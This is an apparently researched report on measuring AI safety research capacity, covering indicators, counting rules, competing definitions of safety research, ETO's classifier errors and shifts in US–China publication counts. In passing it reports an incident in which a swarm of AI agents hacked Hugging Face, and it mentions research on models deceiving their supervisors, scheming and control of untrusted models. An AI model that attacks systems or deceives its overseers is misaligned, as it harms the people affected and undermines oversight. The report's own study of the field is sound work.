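# Measuring where AI safety research capacity sits across countries and AI companies

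## Research capacity and the indicators used to measure it

AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and how to limit the harm they can cause. Universities, government institutes, nonprofit organisations and AI companies all do this research. The field has no agreed definition. A broad one includes robustness, fairness and explainability, while a narrow one covers only misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the oversight of the most advanced general-purpose models. Estimates of where research capacity lies have to rely on indirect indicators such as papers, citations, prizes, staff numbers, grants and company disclosures.

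Measuring research capacity helps show who could do safety research if the world needed more of it. The British government faces this question as a funder of research on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend. Its AI Security Institute runs a fund for this work called the Alignment Project. According to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had reached £27 million and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Private funders face the same question on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than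 $1 billion in 2026. It says there are now more promising projects than people to work on them.

Diplomats also have an interest in measuring this capacity. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to continue their talks and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites former officials who value such talks partly for what Washington can learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An alert system is of little use unless each side has people who can work out what went wrong, and each side will want to know whether the other has them. OpenAI needed such people in July 2026, after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers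 share models. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, it brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, as one of two key outside groups to analyse the breach.

### Capacity, output, quality and influence

Research capacity is the ability to produce good research on chosen problems in the coming years, given people, skill, money, computing power and access to models. Because it concerns future work, it has to be forecast and can't be measured directly from past output. It also depends on which problems are chosen, since a group that has published many papers on image recognition may be unable to switch to deception in language models when a funder asks. Bozeman, Dietz and Gaughan (2001), in *Scientific and technical human capital*, similarly argued that evaluators of research programmes should look less at a project's discrete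 products and more at scientists' careers and their sustained ability to contribute, including their unwritten know-how and the colleagues they can draw on.

Research capacity differs from past output, which is the amount a group has already released, and from the quality and influence of that work. *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) distinguishes between quality, importance and impact. It defines quality as how well the researchers did the work, for instance how original it is and whether it is free of obvious error. Importance is the influence a publication would have if scientists communicated perfectly. Impact is the influence it actually has at a given time, which also depends on where the author works and on the journal's prestige, language and availability.

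Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, has a lot of funding but very little published research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026 and the announcement of its $160 million from Coefficient Giving to July. A count of papers under Resolution's name that summer would have found almost none, because its researchers' earlier work carried the names of previous employers. The size of the grant did not measure its existing capacity either, because the group still had to turn the money into researchers, AI tokens for semi-automated reasoning and graphics processors for experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Conversely, an old laboratory whose leading people left last year would keep its papers,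 reputation and citations, but could do much less research than those indicators suggest.

### What an indicator is

An indicator is something countable, such as papers or staff, that stands in for a property nobody can observe directly. The research policy scholars Molas-Gallart and Ràfols say that a theoretical model always connects the two, whether or not anyone has spelled it out. The model behind a paper count is roughly that groups with more research capacity publish more papers, and that the ratio of research to papers is about the same everywhere. Stating this model explicitly is useful because it makes the reasons to doubt it easier to see.

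Molas-Gallart and Ràfols describe three ways an indicator can fail. First, the model linking the indicator to the property it measures can be sound, but its parameters can differ between the cases being compared. For example, if a database covers English journals better than Chinese ones, the same amount of research yields a different count in each language. Second, the model can be wrong. Third, the indicator can accurately measure a property that isn't relevant to the question. An accurate measure of academic influence, for instance, may still do little to help a ministry identify who could examine a new AI model next month.

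Martin calls such measures "partial indicators". A publication count partly reflects scientific progress and partly reflects the habits of an institution, country or field, including how heavily promotions and grants depend on publishing. He warned against assuming that the effect of these habits is small, or that it is random and averages out in large totals. This warning matters when comparing countries, because their publishing habits differ systematically.

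### From inputs to recognition

Inputs (people, money, computing power and access to models) make research activity possible. That activity leads to published output, which may win recognition. Martin used a similar sequence of scientific activity, production and progress, and defined activity by the inputs that research consumes. Headcounts, grant totals and stocks of AI chips measure inputs; counts of journal articles, conference papers and company reports measure output; and citations, prizes and expert ratings measure recognition. None of the usual indicators measures the activity itself, including experiments and abandoned ideas, so analysts infer it from inputs or output.

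The most common reason that inputs fail to produce research activity is that they come in the wrong proportions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an online essay on the field's labour market, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research training programmes in 2026, a large number for a small field. Yet *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post, reports from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors. If so, another thousand graduates would increase headcount more than capacity. Computing power can also be in short supply. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for funding applications, offers computing resources for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", which suggests that capable university teams may have ideas they cannot test.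 Researchers also differ in their access to models, because a company's staff can examine the inner workings of a model that outsiders can only query.

Publication counts can understate research activity because some work is kept secret. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that publishes counts of research by country, warns that military and commercial researchers may never write up their work, and that it cannot know how much work is hidden. A company that publishes a tenth of its results can have the same research capacity as a university that publishes nearly everything, but far fewer papers.

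Recognition, such as citations and prizes, depends on visibility as well as merit. Martin noted that an eminent scientist's paper may attract more citations than an equally good one by someone less known, and that a mistaken paper can attract many from people correcting it. Citations and prizes still provide some evidence that a group can do good work, but they come late and so describe the group as it was years ago. Input figures are the most current but provide little evidence of that ability.

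Differences in size make research indicators harder to interpret at every stage. Martin found that about two thirds of the studies he sampled used only totals, without adjusting for the number of scientists or their funding. Totals are reasonable for judging who could take on a large programme, since big groups can do more. A funder deciding where to put the next million pounds also needs to know output per person or per pound. Even output per pound is an average over past spending, and the next pound may buy less.

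### Where a piece of research is

To measure a country's research capacity, an analyst must first assign research to countries. This is usually done by affiliation, the organisation an author lists on a paper. ETO gives the example of an imaginary Professor Smith. An article she writes at the University of Texas counts permanently for the United States, even if she later moves to Tokyo. Anything she writes in Tokyo counts for Japan, even though she grew up in Chicago.

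Other ways of assigning a paper to a country can give different answers. A hypothetical paper has five authors: three at a US company (two of them in its London office), one at a British institute and one at a Chinese university. They study a model that the company owns, and a British grant funds the project. Counting by employer places three of the five authors in the US, while counting by workplace places three in Britain. Counting by nationality could give another result, since any of them may have been born elsewhere. The paper would be assigned to Britain by its funder and to the US by the owner of the model.

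Which of these matters depends on the decision being made. A government that wants experts present during an emergency needs to know where researchers work. Nationality matters for judging who might go home if visa rules or salaries changed, and the model's owner matters because it can decide whether anyone gets to repeat the study. A single programme can combine several locations. The Alignment Project, for example, is a British programme with £5.6 million from the American company OpenAI, and it supports projects in eight countries.

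An author's listed affiliation can also misrepresent where the research was done. Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science, describes in Academic Matters' *The abuses and perverse effects of quantitative evaluation in the academy* how universities have offered to pay highly cited researchers elsewhere to add the university's name to their next article, with no real teaching or research duties. Affiliations are a fair guide to where work happened only if no one has a reason to pay for them.

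### Full and fractional counting

Once each author has a country, the analyst needs a rule for sharing out the paper. Under full counting, every country on the paper gets one whole credit. Under fractional counting, the countries divide a single credit among them. For the five-author paper, with all three company researchers listing its US headquarters, the rules give these results:

| Counting rule | United States | United Kingdom | China | Total |
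|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, split by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fractional, split by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Full counting credits each of the three countries with a whole paper, so one paper is counted three times. Splitting the credit by author gives the United States three times as much as either partner. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) distinguishes other variants, including splits by organisation and by address, so readers can't tell from the word "fractional" in a table heading which method produced the numbers.

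Second jobs widen the gap between the counting rules. Suppose one of the company's researchers also lists a Canadian university. Full counting gives Canada a whole credit, as much as the United States gets for three authors. If credit is split by author, as Waltman and van Eck do, the researcher's 0.2 is halved, so Canada receives 0.1 and the United States falls to 0.5. In this example, a bought affiliation therefore earns ten times as much credit under full counting. In practice, the data may not allow such a clean split. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which splits credit by author, states that its treatment of people with posts in two countries depends on how OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications, has recorded them, and that the records may be inconsistent.

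A list of authors does not show who did what, and CSET, the Georgetown research centre that houses ETO, gives this as its reason for crediting every country in full. Waltman and van Eck reply, in effect, that credit should still reflect how many authors each side contributed. If nine of ten authors come from one organisation, that organisation probably did most of the work, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 is a better guess than half each. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the view that the two rules measure different concepts, with full counting a measure of participation. That seems right for capacity. Full counts show how many projects a country took part in, which gives a negotiator some idea of its connections, while a split by author comes closer to measuring the labour it supplied.

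The choice of counting rule can contribute to different conclusions about which country leads. CSET compared its own results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that splits credit by author. CSET found that the United States led in highly cited machine learning research, while the Australian institute found that China did. Both counted papers at or above the 90th citation percentile, but they used different databases, searched for relevant papers differently, and calculated the percentiles over different sets of papers. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal came from the counting rule.

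### Three tests for an indicator

The first check on any indicator is how much of the research it covers. ETO's Research Almanac, an online tool for tracking research by topic, omits unpublished work and articles without an English title or abstract. Some of the articles it includes lack the affiliations needed to place them in a country. Such gaps distort comparisons between countries most when they are larger for some countries than for others. Suppose researchers in one country write 100 safety papers and researchers in another write 150. A database that includes 90% of the first group and 40% of the second would count 90 papers and 60, ranking the countries in the wrong order. If it included half of each group, it would count 50 and 75, which would be too low but would still rank the countries correctly.

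An indicator must also sort the work correctly. A person or program has to decide whether a paper is about safety and which organisation and country it belongs to. ETO says there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular article is "AI safety" research, and it asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Sorting mistakes can go unnoticed because a misfiled paper looks like any other entry in the total.

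The hardest test of an indicator is whether it changes when research capacity changes. *Principles for fair and responsible university assessment* (2022), by INORMS, an international network of research management societies, requires indicators to be sensitive to the characteristic they are meant to measure. Some indicators can change even when capacity hasn't. In *Interview / Yves Gingras*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), Gingras describes a Saudi university that climbed the rankings without building new laboratories. It appointed highly cited researchers as adjuncts, who then listed it as a secondary affiliation. He also points out that a Nobel Prize often rewards work done 20 years earlier, so an indicator based on prizes can miss recent changes in capacity.

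Gingras also distrusts annual rankings because a university has too much inertia to change much in a year. That argument applies only partly to AI safety, where a nonprofit can go from founding to a nine-figure grant in about a month, so a sudden jump may be real. If such a nonprofit hires forty good researchers from a company in the same country, the country's capacity may hardly change, but the headcounts of both organisations change at once and their publication counts perhaps a year later. Citations to the researchers' old papers still count towards the company.

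## How the definition of safety research changes the count

The number of AI safety papers credited to a country or company depends heavily on how the analyst defines the field. No specialist journal or standard database category defines it, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote its own definition, which ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes as "very broad". Other analysts have defined the field much more narrowly.

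### What the definitions include

ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". It reasons that a system can perform well in the laboratory and then fail when it receives unfamiliar or malicious inputs. The definition includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, and testing in deployment, as well as user training and governance measures that affect how a system performs. It excludes general improvements in accuracy, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, research agendas, and the use of AI to address problems outside AI systems, such as crime. It also excludes articles on indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise governments.

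*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrow definition taken from the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies. The definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The paper puts research on discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics class, and research on the reliability of narrow models in another class.

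Narrow definitions also differ from one another. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) cover work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They include robustness but leave out fixes to systems already in use and ways to make models harder to steal, though they think such work may be valuable. In an earlier brief, CSET called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and looked at three technical areas: robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be.

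Four hypothetical papers show how much the choice of definition matters. One presents a defense for an image classifier against adversarial images, which are images altered to fool it.

| Example paper | ETO's broad definition | Silva and Oduro's narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against adversarial images | Safety (robustness) | Reliability |
| Audit of a hiring system for racial bias | Safety (unwanted bias) | Ethics |
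| Study of how a language model represents facts internally | Safety (explainability) | Safety (interpretability) |
| Test of whether a model deceives its supervisors | Safety (alignment) | Safety (deception) |

A university that wrote only the image defence and the hiring audit would have two safety papers under the broad definition and none under the narrow one. Small changes to a paper can also change its classification. Silva and Oduro would count the image defence as safety if it protected a language model, and would classify the interpretability study as ethics if it produced explanations for people affected by a decision. The image defence and the interpretability study would fit CSET's three areas, but the deception test has no obvious place in them.

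### How ETO built its classifier

ETO draws on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, too many to read, so it trained a classifier to apply its definition. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff gathered articles that might concern safety, some from AI research in general and some from conferences, workshops and repositories related to safety. They then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant or not.

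Other CSET researchers then independently labelled 256 of these articles using the same written definition, to test whether it gave consistent answers. The two sets of labels agreed on 75% of the articles and disagreed on about 64. Some of the agreement would have arisen by chance, because two people who each marked a random third of the articles as safety research would agree on about 56% of them.

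Next, the team added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the whole collection into 15% for developing rules, 15% for checking the result and 70% for training. It wrote 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules that each vote on whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates. A keyword rule might vote yes whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". The other 14 check whether an article belongs to a cluster of articles with similar wording.

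The combined votes gave every training article a rough label. ETO trained a statistical model on these labels, compared its output with the human labels, then ran it on the English-language AI articles in the database.

This method extends a few thousand human judgements to a huge literature, but the rules only cover vocabulary that their writers thought of or found in the sample. Safety researchers coin terms quickly, so rules written before "scheming" was a common term may miss a paper about it. Using publication dates is also awkward in a tool for measuring growth, since two articles with identical abstracts could get different labels because one is newer.

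### From flagged papers to true ones

Two figures describe a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged papers that truly belong, and recall is the share of papers that belong that the classifier flags. ETO reports precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8%. If the classifier flags 10,000 papers, the number of true safety papers follows in three steps:

- Of the 10,000 flagged papers, 73.1% are about safety, which makes 7,310. The other 2,690 are mistakes.
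- Those 7,310 are 79.8% of all the true safety papers, so the full number is 7,310 ÷ 0.798, or about 9,160.
- The classifier has therefore missed about 1,850.

The flagged total is only 9% too high, because the wrongly included papers and the missed ones largely cancel out. The list is much less reliable for a funder who uses it to find researchers, since more than a quarter of the papers on it don't belong there.

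These error rates may not hold across the whole database. ETO's accuracy figures imply that roughly three in ten of the articles used to check the classifier were about safety, but ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts safety at only 2% of all AI research. Safety articles are so rare that if the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of articles on other topics, those mistakes would make up about half of that 2%. Checking a random sample of flagged articles from the full database by hand would give a direct estimate of the share wrongly flagged.

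Classifier error rates that differ between countries can put the countries in the wrong order, just as differences in database coverage can. The numbers below are invented for a case in which the database holds every paper from both countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True safety papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| True safety papers flagged | 900 | 840 |
| Other papers wrongly flagged | 300 | 210 |
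| Total flagged | 1,200 | 1,050 |

Country B has written more safety papers, but Country A is counted as having more. This could happen if researchers in B describe the same work in terms that the rules don't cover. The overall accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, because precision for the two countries together is 77% and recall is 79%, close to what ETO reports for its own classifier. ETO gives one precision and one recall for all countries combined, so users can't tell whether its error rates differ by country. It would take larger differences in error rates than the ones in this example to reverse a gap as wide as the one on ETO's *AI safety* page, which shows 11,829 American articles and 6,772 Chinese ones for 2019 to 2024. Countries further down the list are much closer together.

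### Separating safety from ethics

A broad definition also merges two groups of researchers who mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured this separation using 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five language-processing venues, and three conferences on ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning.

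The researchers first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each match and judge whether the paper's main contribution was in either field. This cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442. They then used the keywords to label the remaining papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

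Roytburg and Miller linked researchers who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. They report that 83.1% of these links were between people in the same group (safety or ethics), a measure called homophily. When they instead linked papers that had authors in common, homophily was 71.2%. Some clustering is inevitable because research groups tend to write together, but homophily was still significantly higher than in versions of the network with shuffled labels or rewired links. However, about half of the 4,564 authors in the network had both safety and ethics keywords across their papers, so the two groups are less distinct than the 83.1% figure suggests.

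To find out how fast each field was growing, Silva and Oduro took 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same four on machine learning, three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). A DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to keep doubtful cases in safety or ethics. A second DeepSeek model reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes and dropped any that treated safety or ethics as a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

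Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but kept roughly the same share, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. The growth in safety papers is far too large to be a sorting error. Safety's lead over ethics is less certain, because it is only 69 papers and another company's model matched only 85% of the decisions about which papers to drop. The lead is much clearer at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Nobody using ETO's definition could have observed safety overtaking ethics, because most of the bias research that Silva and Oduro call ethics would have counted as safety.

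Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The two teams mostly agreed about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27.3% the same label. They put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. The labels differ mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness, verification and explainability as safety. Some papers also used safety vocabulary in another sense. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a tracker of three machine-learning conferences, uses a four-class scheme like Silva and Oduro's, so its totals are more comparable with theirs than with ETO's.

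### The case for each definition

The best argument for a broad definition is that research skills carry over between topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from an existing collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so their selection depended more on origin than on vocabulary.

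They found that AI ethics and AI safety research share many methods. Researchers in both fields probe models for harmful behaviour, try to learn what people value, and use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. Both also use autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to look for bias in a model's internal representations, while safety researchers use them to look for concepts that humans can interpret. Someone who has audited hiring systems for bias may therefore have some of the skills needed to test a model for deception.

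Few researchers seem to work across the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The exact percentage should be treated with caution, because their own scores for a sample at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores. Only 59 papers combined the two fields, and none of those dealt with robustness to attacks, which was the topic of about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

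A broad definition is also less arbitrary in places. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, research on attacks against language models counts as safety, but research on similar attacks against image classifiers counts as reliability. ETO's definition avoids that distinction, although some of its boundaries are also debatable, such as excluding most privacy research.

Silva and Oduro also object to narrow definitions on moral grounds. They adopted the companies' definition to show what it leaves out. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they counted mention race, and none names Black communities. They argue that racial harms should count as safety problems. Semafor reported that some people in the field criticised widening the term beyond existential risk, while others praised it.

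A broad count of safety research can also hide an absence of alignment work. When ETO looked for prominent, fast-growing clusters in the literature it counts as safety research, it highlighted data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A country could be strong in all five areas without having any researchers who have tested a model for deception.

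A count based on a narrow definition of safety research can also hide how few papers cover some topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Just 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Counting only main conference papers probably understates this work, because much of it appears in preprints, workshops and company reports.

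A broad count roughly estimates how many people could move into alignment research, given time and retraining. A narrow count, broken down by topic, is needed to find the people who already do this work.

### Work that mainly tracks general capability

Some research that meets even a narrow definition may improve models' capabilities more than their safety. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful.

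In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this overlap occurs. They combined each language model's results on a dozen ability tests into one capability score, then checked whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress. A correlation of 1 would mean both scores ranked the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. In chat models, the correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well models satisfy users, and 0.81 for a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Two tests common in research on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise systems more able than their supervisors, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work for an online forum, around half of the benchmarks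 had high correlations.

If these figures are a fair guide, many papers in a safety count report gains that would have come anyway as models improved. Using the narrow definition does little to exclude these papers. It includes scalable oversight and leaves out most bias research, even though the correlations for the main bias tests were low, at 0.33, 0.29 and −0.37.

A reader of the forum post replied that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety techniques to them, so the two scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* accepted that the correlations don't show causation and could change with a different set of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will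 persist.

Later evidence partly supports the reply. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation built them. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The sample was small, with only 22 models scored on jailbreaks, but the result suggests that developers' choices affect safety a good deal.

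*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks, those with the same capability label tended to rank models in a similar order, while those with the same safety label did not. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. Safety may have several separate parts, in which case skill at improving one may be poor evidence of skill at improving another. ETO, Roytburg and Miller, and Silva and Oduro all sort papers mainly by titles and abstracts, which seldom show whether a safety gain would have come from a more capable model anyway.

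## Publication counts by country and institution

The United States ranks first and China second in the most detailed count of AI safety research by country, with every other country far behind. ETO compiles the count from English-language articles, using its broad definition of AI safety research. The figures cover 2019 to 2024, and ETO last updated its *Research Almanac* website in August 2026.

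| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Estimated articles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 2,500 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 2,100 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 590 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 1,000 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes each country's output grew at a steady rate. On that assumption, China had nearly caught up with the United States by 2024, and India had passed Germany and Britain. If most of China's growth came late in the period, China may already have been ahead. A six-year total favours countries that started early, so it is a poor guide to who is publishing most now. The order of Germany, Britain and India by total also means little, because their totals differ by at most about 11%, which is less than the classifier's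 error.

Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley come next, with 400 to 460 each. Output is more concentrated in China than in the United States. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences account for up to 16% of Chinese articles, while the top two American institutions account for about 9% of American articles.

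### How an article gets its country

ETO uses full counting and assigns countries by affiliation. Its program tries to match each affiliation, as the author wrote it, to an entry in ROR, a public registry of research organisations. If it finds a match, the program assigns the article the country listed in that entry. If not, a model tries to identify the country from the affiliation's text.

ETO often cannot assign an article to a country. Across its whole database, which covers every field of science, it has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations and no author data for 21% of the articles. An article without affiliations stays in the world total, but ETO may be unable to count it for any country, so every country's share is too low.

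ETO does not publish the number of safety articles without a country, but its other figures suggest that it is large. The American and Chinese shares imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles. If every article had a country, the national counts would add up to at least that total, because full counting counts an article once for each country its authors are in. The ten leading countries add up to only 31,796. Reaching 56,000 would take about 26 more countries publishing as much as Japan, which ranks tenth with 931. That is implausible, so thousands of safety articles probably have no country. For all AI research, the same calculation requires only about 14 more countries publishing as much as the tenth.

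Preprints may be part of the reason. Much AI research first appears on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and its records have lacked reliable affiliations. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reported in February that the COMET project had just produced the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv, by training a small language model to extract the affiliations. Conference papers have gaps too. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took affiliations from OpenAlex where they could. They had a language model read the first page of the remaining papers and looked up by hand whatever it could not identify.

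### Three editions of the same count

ETO has published three editions of its safety figures, each covering six years. Over the three editions, the American share fell by almost half, while China's stayed the same.

| Years covered | All safety articles | US share | US articles | China's share | Chinese articles | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | about 3,600 | 3.3 |
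| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | about 5,400 | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 | 1.7 |

ETO gave only rounded totals and shares for the first two editions, so the article counts in those rows are products of the two.

The article counts don't show that American safety research is in decline, despite the falling share. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so 2024 should have contained more American articles than 2018, and the total should have risen above 13,500. Instead, it fell to 11,829. Rounding can't explain the drop, because the second edition's figures imply at least 13,100 American articles. ETO must have removed American articles from years it had already counted.

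Subtracting 2024 from the current total and adding a figure for 2018, again assuming steady growth, gives about 10,700 American articles for 2018 to 2023. That is some 2,800 fewer than ETO reported at the time, which is a rough estimate of the number removed. The same method gives about 5,000 for China, close to the 5,400 reported earlier, but this estimate is much less certain because China's output grew so fast.

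#### What ETO changed

ETO overhauled its database in October 2025, between the second and third editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes three changes. ETO built its own program for matching affiliations to organisations, which added more than 3.5 million links between articles and countries. It also replaced the model that assigns articles to research fields, and it stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the publications in ETO's database.

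The new affiliation program is the most likely cause of the missing American articles. ETO warned that its corrections to countries and affiliations had lowered some publication counts. Google's fall in the ranking of organisations also fits this explanation. Google was the top producer of safety articles in the second edition but is seventh in the third, even though five of the six years covered are the same. Google's researchers describe their employer in many ways, and ETO gives "Google UK" and "Google Cloud Services" as examples of names that are hard to match.

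The other two changes are less convincing explanations. The safety label comes from a separate classifier, so new research fields should not affect it directly. ETO found that the loss of Web of Science affected regions and fields fairly evenly. The world total of safety articles is about 56,000, within the range of 55,000 to 60,000 expected if 2024 had matched 2023 or continued the earlier growth. The articles still seem to be in the database, but fewer of them count as American.

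It is unclear whether the new count is more accurate, because ETO may have removed incorrect American labels or lost correct ones. For instance, an article that remains in the database through another source could have lost an address that only Web of Science supplied. The number of safety articles that changed country would help settle this, but ETO has not published it.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, has no documented explanation. The only entry in the database's change log between November 2023 and October 2025 records the addition of new subjects. The world total grew by about 15,000 articles between the first two editions, but the American, Chinese and European counts together grew by only about 5,700, leaving more than 9,000 outside those three counts. In the current edition, India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 articles over all six years. A large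 part of the increase was therefore probably articles with no recorded country, which lower every country's share even if no country publishes less.

ETO's figures for AI research as a whole changed much less. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports an American share of 18% for 2017 to 2022, and it is now 14%, a drop of about a fifth, compared with almost half in safety. The number of American AI articles rose from about 216,000 to 261,681. Whatever reduced the American safety count seems to have affected safety articles more than other AI articles, perhaps because more of them are preprints.

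#### Why the ratio is more reliable than the shares

The ratio of American to Chinese articles is less sensitive to missing affiliations than either country's share. Suppose a field has 1,000 articles, 400 of them American and 200 Chinese. If 30% of each country's articles are missing affiliations, the counts fall to 280 and 140. The American share drops from 40% to 28% and the Chinese share from 20% to 14%, but the ratio is still 2. The ratio changes only if one country loses a larger fraction of its articles than the other.

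ETO's ratio of American to Chinese articles fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the three editions, so evenly missing affiliations cannot be the whole explanation. The removal of American articles and faster growth in China each account for some of the fall. Within the current edition, where revisions between editions don't affect the comparison, China's output in 2024 was 4.65 times its 2019 level, while America's was 1.66 times its 2019 level, so the ratio fell by almost two thirds. China has clearly been catching up in the research that ETO counts as safety, but the change from 40% to 21% is not a reliable measure of how fast.

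### Lag, duplicates and former employers

ETO advises treating the latest two years of its data as possibly incomplete, because databases take time to add new articles. This delay can distort growth rates if databases add one country's papers sooner than another's. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* has the same problem with OpenAlex and treats its 2025 figures as provisional.

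More importantly, a count ending in 2024 misses most recent safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 AI safety papers under a narrow definition at three machine-learning conferences since 2019. Three quarters date from 2025 and 2026, even though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS, one of the three conferences. ETO's current table would leave out any serious alignment work that a country began in 2025.

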